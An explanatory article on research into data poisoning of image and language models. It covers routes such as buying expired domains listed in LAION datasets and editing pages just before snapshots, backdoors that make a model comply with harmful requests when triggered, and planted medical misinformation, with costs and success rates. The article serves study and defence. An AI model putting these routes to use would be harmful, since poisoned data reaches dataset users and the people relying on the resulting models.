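# Research on data poisoning attacks: how they are measured without causing harm, and the ethics of doing so

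## What is data poisoning, and why not test it on real datasets?

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that a machine learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as captioned photographs for an image model, or web pages, books and computer code for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit the examples, without checking whether the examples are genuine. Developers collect much of this data from the open web, where anyone can write, so security researchers want to know how much damage an outsider could do. The most direct way to find out would be to poison a dataset that people use, but that would cause them much of the harm the research aims to prevent.

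NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. NIST sorts poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning lowers the quality of the whole model. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

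Suppose a fruit packer trains a camera to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, using 10,000 labelled photographs. A saboteur with access to the photographs might swap the labels on a few thousand of them, and the camera would sort all kinds of tomatoes badly. A rival grower might instead add pictures of one green-striped variety, all labelled unripe, so that the camera rejects that variety even when ripe but sorts the others correctly. The saboteur could also plant a backdoor by adding pictures of unripe tomatoes with a small blue sticker in the frame and labelling them ripe. The camera would then work normally on ordinary crates but accept any unripe tomato with a blue sticker.

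The packer would probably notice the swapped labels within a day. NIST says that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures because the figures drop so far. The sticker could go unnoticed for years, since ordinary test photographs don't contain one. Typical evaluations can also miss a backdoor in a language model, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know what to look for. They report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears, and compare it with a control run that uses either the same test without the trigger or the same training without the poison.

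Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers often use the same word, including "poisoning", for different things. Their review separates data poisoning, where the victim trains a model in the usual way on data the attacker has corrupted, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model.

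The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned items. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

### How large datasets reach their users

Nobody can check billions of examples by hand, and most users of the largest datasets don't get the examples from the datasets' makers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) divides large datasets into two kinds by how their makers publish them.

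A distributed dataset is a list of web addresses, usually with a caption or label beside each one, and every user downloads the content afresh. LAION-5B, a well-known example, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. The non-profit behind it explains in LAION's *Questions, answered* that it downloaded the images, scored how well each matched its text, and then discarded them. Reasons for publishing this way include storage costs, privacy and copyright. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) describes a recent trend towards text datasets that users rebuild from addresses, and warns that copies obtained at different times may not match.

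When a dataset is a list of web addresses, the images downloaded later can differ greatly from those its makers saw. Carlini and colleagues had the original images of one such dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, as downloaded in 2018, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match, so a mismatch is not evidence of an attack. But the person who trains on the list may get different images from the person who assembled it. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this by changing what a listed address returns after the dataset's makers have looked at it.

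The other kind of dataset is a snapshot, a fixed copy of changing content, taken at one time and reused for training. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2007, both publish snapshots. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same files. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes a page shortly before it is copied. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but if the page is copied before they do, the attacker's change stays in that snapshot.

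### Four steps from a web page to a model's behaviour

A real attack succeeds only if it gets through four steps. The poisoned material must get into the dataset. It must survive the filters developers use to remove spam, duplicates and badly written text. It must then change the model that trains on it, and the change must last until somebody uses the model.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, turned the first two steps into arithmetic. For a given route into the data, they multiply three probabilities:

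P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler's extracted text keeps it) × P(filters let it through)

Each factor after the first applies only to material that has passed the earlier steps. For public comment sections, the product was about 0.13% of web pages. Even Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. Automated advertisements, like comment sections, let an outsider put words on someone else's page, but they failed as a route because their content never appears in the plain text that the crawling process extracts.

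Researchers can measure the effect of poisoned data on a model through training runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make models of every size they tried produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in the input.

It is less clear whether the effect lasts. Developers first pretrain a language model on general text, then post-train it to act as an assistant or an agent. Clean data in the later stages can weaken the planted behaviour. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, their larger models kept less than 15% of the effect after post-training. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which behaviour planted during pretraining outlasted the later stages. The two findings need not conflict, because unlearning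 a mild preference is different from unlearning a sharp response to a trigger.

The steps also interact, so a result about one step can be misleading about the whole process. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. But some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removes gibberish-type poison while keeping roughly two thirds of planted false claims. At least for those developers, the type of poison that is most convenient to study is therefore among the least likely to reach the model.

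### Most research starts at the third step

Carlini and colleagues complained in 2023 that a very large literature starts from the assumption that an attacker can modify the training data. Hundreds of papers study what the poison does, whether it can stay hidden, how to defend against it and how to beat the defence. Few had examined whether an attacker could get poison into a widely used dataset. In slides for a talk on the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and almost no "real" attacks.

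There is a reasonable defence for the usual practice of granting the attacker access to the data. Every study of this kind needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change, what resources they have, and what they want. Assuming access keeps the experiment clean, and if poison did nothing even then, the question of access would hardly matter. But a 90% success rate misleads readers who take it as a measure of danger, because it applies to an attacker who has already got past the first two steps. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning also assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train the model.

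In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Since then, people have begun trying openly. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reported on a campaign that asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers an endless supply of faulty computer code, with the stated aim of damaging the models. He also wrote that companies might be able to filter out the code. The campaign shows that some people are willing to attack, but their effect on any model is still unknown.

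### Who would pay for a real test

A research team could in principle settle the matter by running all four steps in public. Even setting aside ethics rules and the law, the harm would fall on third parties, people affected by the experiment who are neither researchers nor consenting participants.

If researchers poisoned a real dataset, its maintainers would have to find the material, warn their users and perhaps withdraw the dataset. Volunteer editors would also have to clean up after the experiment. Carlini and colleagues accepted that planting bad edits on Wikipedia would be the most accurate way to measure how fast editors remove them, but they refused to do it because they thought it unethical. Tests on live websites would also put the sites' owners and readers at risk. Graf and colleagues kept their test material off real websites, citing the risk to users and systems. Some of it promotes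 one vaccine maker over another, and people would read it on a live page long before a crawler collected it.

Poisoning a real dataset would also affect the students or companies that might download it and train on the altered data without knowing it. Some downloaders build new datasets from it. Carlini and colleagues found that two later image collections consist almost entirely of pictures from one part of LAION-5B, so poisoned images in that part would pass into them. The largest group affected would be people who use models trained on any of these datasets, most of whom have never heard of the original.

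A milder payload would do less damage, but researchers would still not have anyone's consent. They can also observe the last two steps in public only if someone outside the team trains a model on the planted data, so the experiment can succeed only by altering a stranger's model.

### Why the harm may be impossible to undo

Reverting a change undoes ordinary vandalism, but it doesn't remove poisoned training data from copies already made. If a researcher put a false image at a web address listed in a distributed dataset and later took it down, future downloaders would be safe, but everyone who had already fetched the image would keep it. A snapshot is worse, because even people who download it years later receive the bad version. When publishers asked for removals, Common Crawl's director explained in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the organisation cannot edit its archive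 files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the material out of later crawls and hides it from its search tools.

Withdrawing a whole dataset does not remove the copies people have already downloaded either. After a report in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, its makers took it offline and told users to delete or clean their copies. Eight months later, when it released a cleaned version, LAION (2024) was still urging laboratories that used the old one to switch. It cannot control past releases that circulate through file-sharing networks. DukeMTMC, a collection of videos recorded on the campus of Duke University, went offline in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers published after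 that date that use the data.

Neither case involved poison. A researcher who had planted the material would have an exact list of what to remove, which LAION did not, so repair would be easier for anyone who heard the warning and acted on it. The 135 papers are a reason to doubt that everyone would. Models already trained on the data are also a problem, because removing the effect of poisoned pretraining data may mean training again from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note.

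### What researchers do instead

Researchers rely on proxies, which are experiments or measurements that stand in for a real attack. In local modification, they alter a private copy of a dataset and train on it, so that nobody else receives the altered data. Carlini and colleagues did this with images from the dataset LAION-400M. In passive measurement, researchers observe public systems without tampering with their content. The same team bought expired web domains that image datasets still listed and counted the requests, without serving any images. Sealed tests use closed copies of real systems, while consented tests have the agreement of the people in charge of the systems. Graf and colleagues, for instance, posted their comments to WordPress blogs that ran only on their own machines.

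## How is an attack simulated on a private copy of a dataset?

In local modification, a research team acts as both attacker and victim on its own copy of a dataset. The result depends heavily on which files the team let itself change and what it compared the poisoned model with. Readers can't learn either from the success rate alone.

### From threat model to trained model

The team first defines the threat model, because every later step has to stay within the powers it gives the attacker. These powers vary a lot between studies. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training documents at will and who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. In their work on image datasets, Carlini and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can change what a small number of web addresses return. This attacker cannot edit the captions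 or add addresses to the list, and has no inside knowledge of the dataset's makers.

Next the team picks a corpus, the body of data it will train on, ideally one that developers use and that this attacker could reach. The team alters only what the threat model allows and keeps everything else the same. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) were unusually strict about this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained one group of language models on statements that name the wrong capital for a country, and a second group on the same statements with the right capital. The number of statements, their wording, their position in the text and the training schedule were the same for both groups. Any difference in the models' behavior is therefore probably due to the false capitals, not to the amount of training text about capitals.

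The team then trains a model on the altered copy in the ordinary way and compares it with a control. For a backdoor, the cheapest control is the same model given inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave their models the openings of 300 texts that they had kept out of training, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations. If the poison has no trigger, as with a false fact, the team has to train a second model on clean data, which can double the cost.

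Finally, a careful team repeats the whole run with different random seeds. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce noticeably different models, so a single run's result may be due to chance. Souly and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds and reported the average, lowest and highest values.

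### Replacing images in LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues modified a local copy of LAION-400M to test whether the access they had measured would be enough to change a model. Carlini and Terzis had earlier poisoned models trained on 3 million images, but their attacker could write the captions as well as choose the pictures. LAION-400M is more than 100 times larger, and its captions are in a published list that an outsider cannot edit.

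The team trained an OpenCLIP model, an open-source version of CLIP. A CLIP model turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its caption. To label a new picture, the model chooses the candidate label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. If one photograph appears in the training data under many captions about apples, its embedding moves towards the embedding of "apple", whatever the photograph shows.

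The researchers tried to make the model give a chosen photograph a particular wrong label from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless photograph as unsuitable. The filter compares a picture's embedding with a list of forbidden concepts and flags the picture if the similarity passes a threshold.

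For each goal, the team chose ten targets, and for each target it replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of the dataset with the chosen photograph. It replaced only images from expired web domains that were for sale, and it capped the total price of the domains at $1,000 per goal.

Because the attacker cannot rewrite captions, the researchers could target only words that already appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and they picked their ten object classes from those words. Their result therefore applies to an attacker who is willing to target a common word. Someone who wanted a photograph to pass for a rare orchid might not find enough matching captions on cheap domains. For the safety filter, the team used captions that the dataset's index already marked as unsafe.

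Training a CLIP model on 400 million images is expensive, so the researchers put all 20 attacks into one training run. Training took 32 passes through the data (epochs) on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained model gave the chosen photograph the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. The attack on the filter worked for 90% of the photographs according to the paper's appendix, and "above 90%" according to its main text.

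For each target, the 1,000 replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, or one image in 400,000. (The appendix gives this figure with an extra zero.) But the model trained on all 20 sets of replacements together, which would total about 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the data, if no two sets overlapped.

The percentages also come from only ten targets per goal, so 60% means six photographs and 90% means nine. Even if the ten attempts had been separate experiments with equal chances of success, the 95% confidence interval for six successes would run from about 26% to 88%. They were not separate, because they all depended on the same model, and another seed might have given four successes or eight. Researchers also cannot tell from one run whether the 20 attacks helped or hindered each other, or how well a single attack would have done alone.

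Carlini and colleagues do not describe training a clean model alongside the poisoned one. This hardly matters for the wrong labels, because a clean model would very rarely choose the wrong class that the researchers had picked in advance, out of 1,000 classes, six times in ten. The evidence from the safety filter is weaker, because any filter raises some false alarms. If the untouched filter already flagged one of the ten harmless photographs, the attack could account for at most eight.

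The simulation also skipped the developer's filters. Each attack depended on 1,000 copies of the same photograph, and a developer who removed duplicates would probably delete most of the poison. The experiment shows that someone with $1,000 and no control over captions could change the behaviour of a model whose developer trains on the downloaded images without filtering them.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

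Alber and colleagues used the same method on text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025). Their study examines false medical claims, which need no trigger, and uses The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used to train language models.

According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, which made up about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing medical falsehoods. They then made copies of The Pile in which these falsehoods replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies produced more misinformation about the poisoned topics, and more harmful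 answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not poisoned.

The team then reduced the share of poisoned data to look for a lower limit. TechSpot reports that when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a language model trained on clean data also makes medical mistakes. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a comparison from the study, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 generated articles, which cost the researchers $5.

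An increase of 4.8% can mean 4.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 14.8% of answers, or a relative rise, for example from 10% to about 10.5%. The popular accounts repeat the number without specifying which. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives a p-value of 0.038 for the increase. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, which is slightly below the conventional limit of 5%. Carew also considers the team's use of only one training dataset a significant limitation.

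Standard tests did not reveal the damage, as the poisoned models scored about as well as the control models on five medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One likely reason is that the poison affects a few topics while the benchmarks cover all of medicine. Another may be the form of the questions. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, some models rated the true answer as more likely than the false one when they compared the two, but asserted the false one when they wrote freely, so they would pass a multiple-choice test.

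The study's evidence about access is weaker than that of Carlini and colleagues, who could price each domain. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. An outsider could write in such places, but the percentage doesn't measure how much of that writing would reach a finished dataset. Alber and colleagues put their articles straight into their copies, so no crawler had to collect them and no filter could remove them. They also replaced existing text, whereas someone who publishes new web pages can only add text. At a dose of 0.001%, that difference is probably negligible.

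TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Nobody carried out that attack. The researchers calculated the estimate by keeping the poisoning rate at 0.001%, so it holds only if the attack's success depends on the rate rather than the number of poisoned documents. NYU Langone, the hospital system that employs the team's leader, wrote in its summary that the researchers injected misinformation into models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". This conflicts with the other accounts, in which they trained their own models on altered copies of The Pile.

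### What a good control rules out

Only some of the changes that training makes to a model come from the poison. Tian and Rizoiu gave a broad knowledge test of 14,042 questions to a model they had trained on false capitals. It scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the same model before the extra training, but only 0.31 points lower than the model trained on the true capitals, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, a model trained on a false fact about the spleen scored 8 points lower than the original model and 0.21 points lower than the truthful control. Most of the damage came from the extra training itself, during which models tend to forget some of what they knew.

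Tian and Rizoiu also ran a case study with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained one group of models on the false posts, one on corrected versions of the same posts and one on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The claimed arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text.

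The neutral group controls for what the models already believed and for the general effects of further training. But models might also talk about arson arrests simply because they have read a lot about arson and the police, so the corrected group is needed to separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of the posts' subject.

Scoring such answers takes human judgement, and someone who knows which model wrote an answer may judge it more harshly. Tian and Rizoiu had two people independently label all 240 answers in the study, in different shuffled orders and without knowing how each model had been trained. The two labellers agreed on whether each answer asserted arson arrests. This precaution matters for medical answers too, since it is harder to decide whether a sentence is "harmful" than whether it is gibberish.

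The bushfire experiment also shows how much the result can depend on the seed. The 15 assertions came from three training runs with 12 answers each, which produced 5, 2 and 8. The second run alone would have given a rate of 17%, and the third alone 67%. Neither control produced more than 1 assertion in 12 answers with any seed, so the effect is real, but its size is very uncertain after only three runs.

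Clean models disagree with each other as well, and researchers can subtract that disagreement. Tian and Rizoiu trained two truthful models, A and B, that differed only in their seeds, and compared them with a poisoned model P on the same tasks. They write T(X, Y) for the share of tasks on which model X chooses correctly and model Y makes a particular error, such as choosing the planted answer. The part of the change that they attribute to the poison is then

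T(excess) = T(A, P) − ½ × [T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

If P makes the planted error on 10% of the tasks that A gets right, this looks like a 10% effect. If A and B differ from each other in the same way on 3% of tasks, only 7% remains. (These figures are invented. The shares are of all tasks, so to be exact, A is right and P wrong on 10% of them.)

### How researchers measure a planted behaviour

The tomato-sorting camera with the blue-sticker backdoor illustrates the three measures that researchers report most often for backdoors. The attack success rate is the share of unripe tomatoes with a blue sticker that the camera accepts. Clean accuracy is the share of tomatoes without a sticker that it sorts correctly. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the camera ignores something similar to the trigger, such as a green sticker. An attacker wants all three to be high. A camera with low near-trigger accuracy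 would accept fruit with any sticker, and the packer would soon notice.

Souly and colleagues used these measures for a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German. They define clean accuracy as the share of answers that stay in English when the trigger is absent. This is narrower than the usual definition, accuracy on an ordinary test, because a model could stay in English every time and still have become worse at arithmetic.

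In another experiment, the researchers built this kind of check into the training data. The backdoor was supposed to make an assistant comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, in which the assistant complied, they added one in which it refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. Without these added examples, the model might have learned to comply with everything, and a high attack success rate would not have been evidence of a backdoor.

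Gibberish calls for a different measure. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, each in light of the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Random text has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of continuations with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded at that level. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Perplexity is of little use for measuring attacks like that of Alber and colleagues, because a well-written falsehood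 can have as low a perplexity as a true statement.

The measured effect of an attack also depends on what researchers ask the model. Tian and Rizoiu first tested directly whether their eight models preferred the false capital to the true one, and the models did so in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The same models then played a guessing game, in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a choice between eight cities. In the game, they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than truthfully trained models did. A paper that reported only the direct test would give a success rate near 100% for poison that changed a minority of decisions in the game. The game also revealed damage that the direct test could not. One model's share of correct choices fell from 88.1% to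 61.7%, mostly because it began to choose cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one.

### One attempt or many

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the planted behaviour once and not the next time. Researchers borrow two measures from tests of computer programming, where a "pass" is a program that works. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample shows the behaviour. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples does. If each sample has the same probability p, independently of the others, then

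Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a behaviour appears in 5% of a model's samples, the probability that it appears at least once in 32 independent samples is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The 5% figure is relevant to a user who asks one question, but 81% is more realistic when an attacker can keep trying or a company's agent repeats a task all day.

Controls need to be scored with the same metric. If a clean model shows the behaviour in 1% of samples, for instance because it makes the same mistake by accident, its Pass@32 is about 28%. Comparing the poisoned model's Pass@32 of 81% with the clean model's per-sample rate of 1% would greatly exaggerate the effect.

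The formula is also wrong when samples are not independent. The average of 5% could mean that one prompt in twenty always triggers the behaviour and the others never do, in which case 32 attempts at each prompt give the same 5% as one attempt. To avoid this, researchers draw several samples for every prompt, estimate Pass@k for each prompt and average the results. With n samples, of which c show the behaviour, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n.

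Whether attempts succeed independently of each other matters most for weak backdoors. In the most lightly poisoned run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behaviour appeared on 1.4% of prompts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about three times in four. If only the same few prompts triggered the behaviour, attempts with any others would fail. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single seed.

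### Do laboratory attackers have too much power?

The LAION-400M simulation is unusual because the researchers had measured what the attacker could reach. Simulations usually just grant the attacker access, and some researchers think this has misled the field. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues this about federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, each compute an update to a shared model from their own private data, and a central server combines the updates. An attacker who controls some of the devices can corrupt the updates they send.

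Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy usually assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. They gave the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones. They argued that anyone who could do this would make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who can only poison the data on them, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and manipulates the updates directly.

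When they reran the attacks within these limits, the attacks lost most of their effect. With poisoned data on 0.1% of devices and no defence, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on a handwriting dataset, from 86.6% to 85.1% on a set of small photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Simple defences limited the loss to less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of devices compromised. They concluded that the findings of earlier worst-case analyses do not apply to systems in use.

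Their own limits, which they took from surveys and discussions with experts, are partly a matter of judgement. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of such systems and perhaps also an interest in finding them safe. The study left out backdoors, which can do harm without lowering overall accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper argues that a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, so a loss of two points is not obviously harmless.

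He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, extend the objection to language models. They find the assumption of access poorly justified because developers often keep their data secret, clean it thoroughly, and supervise the generation or annotation of much of the material for later training stages. An attacker who does insert poison has no control over what happens to the model afterwards. They still want research to continue, with more work on how poison could enter the data at all, and name web crawling as one realistic route.

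Simulating a worst case is useful for testing defences, because a defence that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one. But an attack that works when the attacker controls a quarter of all devices may do nothing when the attacker controls a thousandth of them.

Researchers can still learn what to test next from an experiment that gives the attacker unrealistic powers. Carlini and Terzis let their attacker write captions, although nobody can change the captions in a published list. Their attack worked, so it was worth testing whether the attacker needed to write captions. Carlini and colleagues found that this was unnecessary. If the first attack had failed, there would have been little reason to pay for a training run on 400 million images.

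The two sides disagree less than they may seem to, because an attacker's skill and an attacker's access are separate assumptions. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed stronger attacks than those in the existing literature, then limited the number of devices the attacker controlled. Assuming the worst about skill is reasonable because anyone can copy a published method. Access, however, costs money for each phone or web domain, and researchers can often find out the price.

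## How was access to image datasets measured without poisoning them?

Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of ten published image datasets an outsider could take over by buying expired web domains, and how much the domains would cost. They then bought a few such domains. They served no images from them, but counted how many people tried to download some.

### What the buyer of an expired domain controls

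Every web address contains a domain name, which its holder rents from a company called a registrar, usually by the year. If the holder stops paying, they lose the name and anyone else can rent it. Requests for the old addresses then go to the new holder's server, which can return any file.

Suppose a bakery's website has forty captioned photographs of bread, and a dataset lists their addresses and captions. The bakery closes and its domain expires, but the list stays the same. Whoever registers the domain next can choose which picture goes with each caption in every later download. People who downloaded the dataset while the bakery was open still have the original photographs.

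Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on criminals who bought expired domains and used them to steal data or spread malware. Some of these domains had belonged to defunct banks, and some still supplied code to other websites. It remained unclear how much of a training dataset someone could reach in the same way.

### Counting the domains for sale

The researchers looked up every domain name in the datasets in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres in different places. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist, so a temporary fault would rarely have misled them. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar also listed it for sale. They left out names that speculators were holding for resale, because these are often expensive and slow to buy, so an attacker with patience and money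 could get more domains than they counted.

They then calculated how much of each dataset a fixed budget would buy, taking the domains with the most images per dollar first. The budget was $10,000 in the first version of the paper, from 2023, and $1,000 in the revised version. These are six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
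|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | at least 33 |
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions 3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

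(The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from the first version, because the revised table has a blank there.)

Even these small percentages amount to many images because the lists are long. For LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 images, and the simulated attacks on that dataset used only 1,000 images per target. The revised text of the paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, but that range is for the old $10,000 budget. For the same ten datasets, the $1,000 column runs from 0.01% to 0.61%.

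Carlini and colleagues concluded that datasets become easier to poison as they age. The three oldest, all collections of faces, had the largest shares of images on expired domains, between 3.70% and 6.48%. Age explains only part of the variation, since COYO-700M had a larger share than CC-3M, which is four years older. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper, and they checked it on the day of its release. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

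The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers extend the claim to every dataset they studied, but in the caption of their cost chart they say only that $60 is "often" enough. The narrower claim is safer, because $1,000 would have bought only around 0.01% of LAION-2B-en.

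An attack could also cost more than $60. That sum buys the cheapest images, whatever their captions, and the attacker has to keep paying for the domains until somebody downloads the dataset.

### Counting the people who download

By 2022 some of these datasets were many years old, and it wasn't obvious that anyone still downloaded the images. If every laboratory reused an old copy, an attacker would gain nothing by buying the domains. To find out, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset. Three were the available domains with the most images, and they picked the other three at random.

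The researchers set up a server that recorded the time of each request, the full web address requested, the technical details sent by the visitor's software, and a hash of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, so the researchers could tell when two requests came from the same IP address without storing the address itself.

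About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six per second. Search engines and other automated visitors turn up at any domain, so the team needed a way to recognise people who were downloading a dataset. They assumed that each downloader used a single IP address, and tested every address over a period of time with two rules:

recall = (listed images the address requested) ÷ (all listed images on the team's domains for that dataset), at least 90%

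precision = (requests for listed images) ÷ (all requests from the address to those domains), at least 50%

The address also had to request at least one image from each of the six otherwise unrelated domains.

Suppose the six domains had 500 listed images between them. A student who downloads the whole dataset requests all 500 and nothing else, which passes both tests. A search engine that follows old links might request 30 of the images and 400 other pages, which fails both. Someone who wants only the dogs might request 20 images and nothing else, which gives perfect precision but a recall of 4%.

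For CC-3M, Carlini and colleagues reported the monthly traffic at each stage:

| Rules applied | IP addresses | Image requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

The recall rule does nearly all the filtering. The 64 remaining addresses are less than 3% of the visitors but made 55% of the requests, about 440 each. The other 2,337 addresses averaged about ten. The difference is so large that the rules probably separated people who wanted the whole dataset from everyone else.

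Two other observations support this. About 77% of the traffic to the domains came from software that identified itself as a particular version of Firefox from early 2020, as img2dataset, the program LAION recommends for downloading its datasets, does by default. The researchers also plotted the requests for Conceptual 12M over time and found that most downloaders requested the images in the order the dataset lists them. That order is random, so it would be hard to match by accident. Some downloaders finished the list in a few hours, while others took weeks.

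The rules are more likely to miss real downloads than to count false ones. If a laboratory splits a download across twenty machines, each machine may fail the recall test. The plot also showed that some people paused and resumed a few hours later from a different IP address. People who download only part of a dataset also fail the test, which matters most for the largest datasets. According to Carlini and colleagues, people rarely download the billion-image datasets in full and mostly use them as a source for smaller collections. This may be why the table lists only seven downloads a month for LAION-2B-en and 29 for the much smaller CC-3M.

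Other errors make the count too high. A person who downloads the same dataset on two computers counts twice. A request shows only that a program tried to fetch an image, and whoever runs it may never train a model. The researchers themselves downloaded CC-3M in 2023 without training one.

In the worked example, 64 addresses a month pass both rules for CC-3M, but the table lists "at least 29" downloads a month. The researchers don't explain the difference, so the lower number is safer to quote.

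### Did the count cover six months or twelve?

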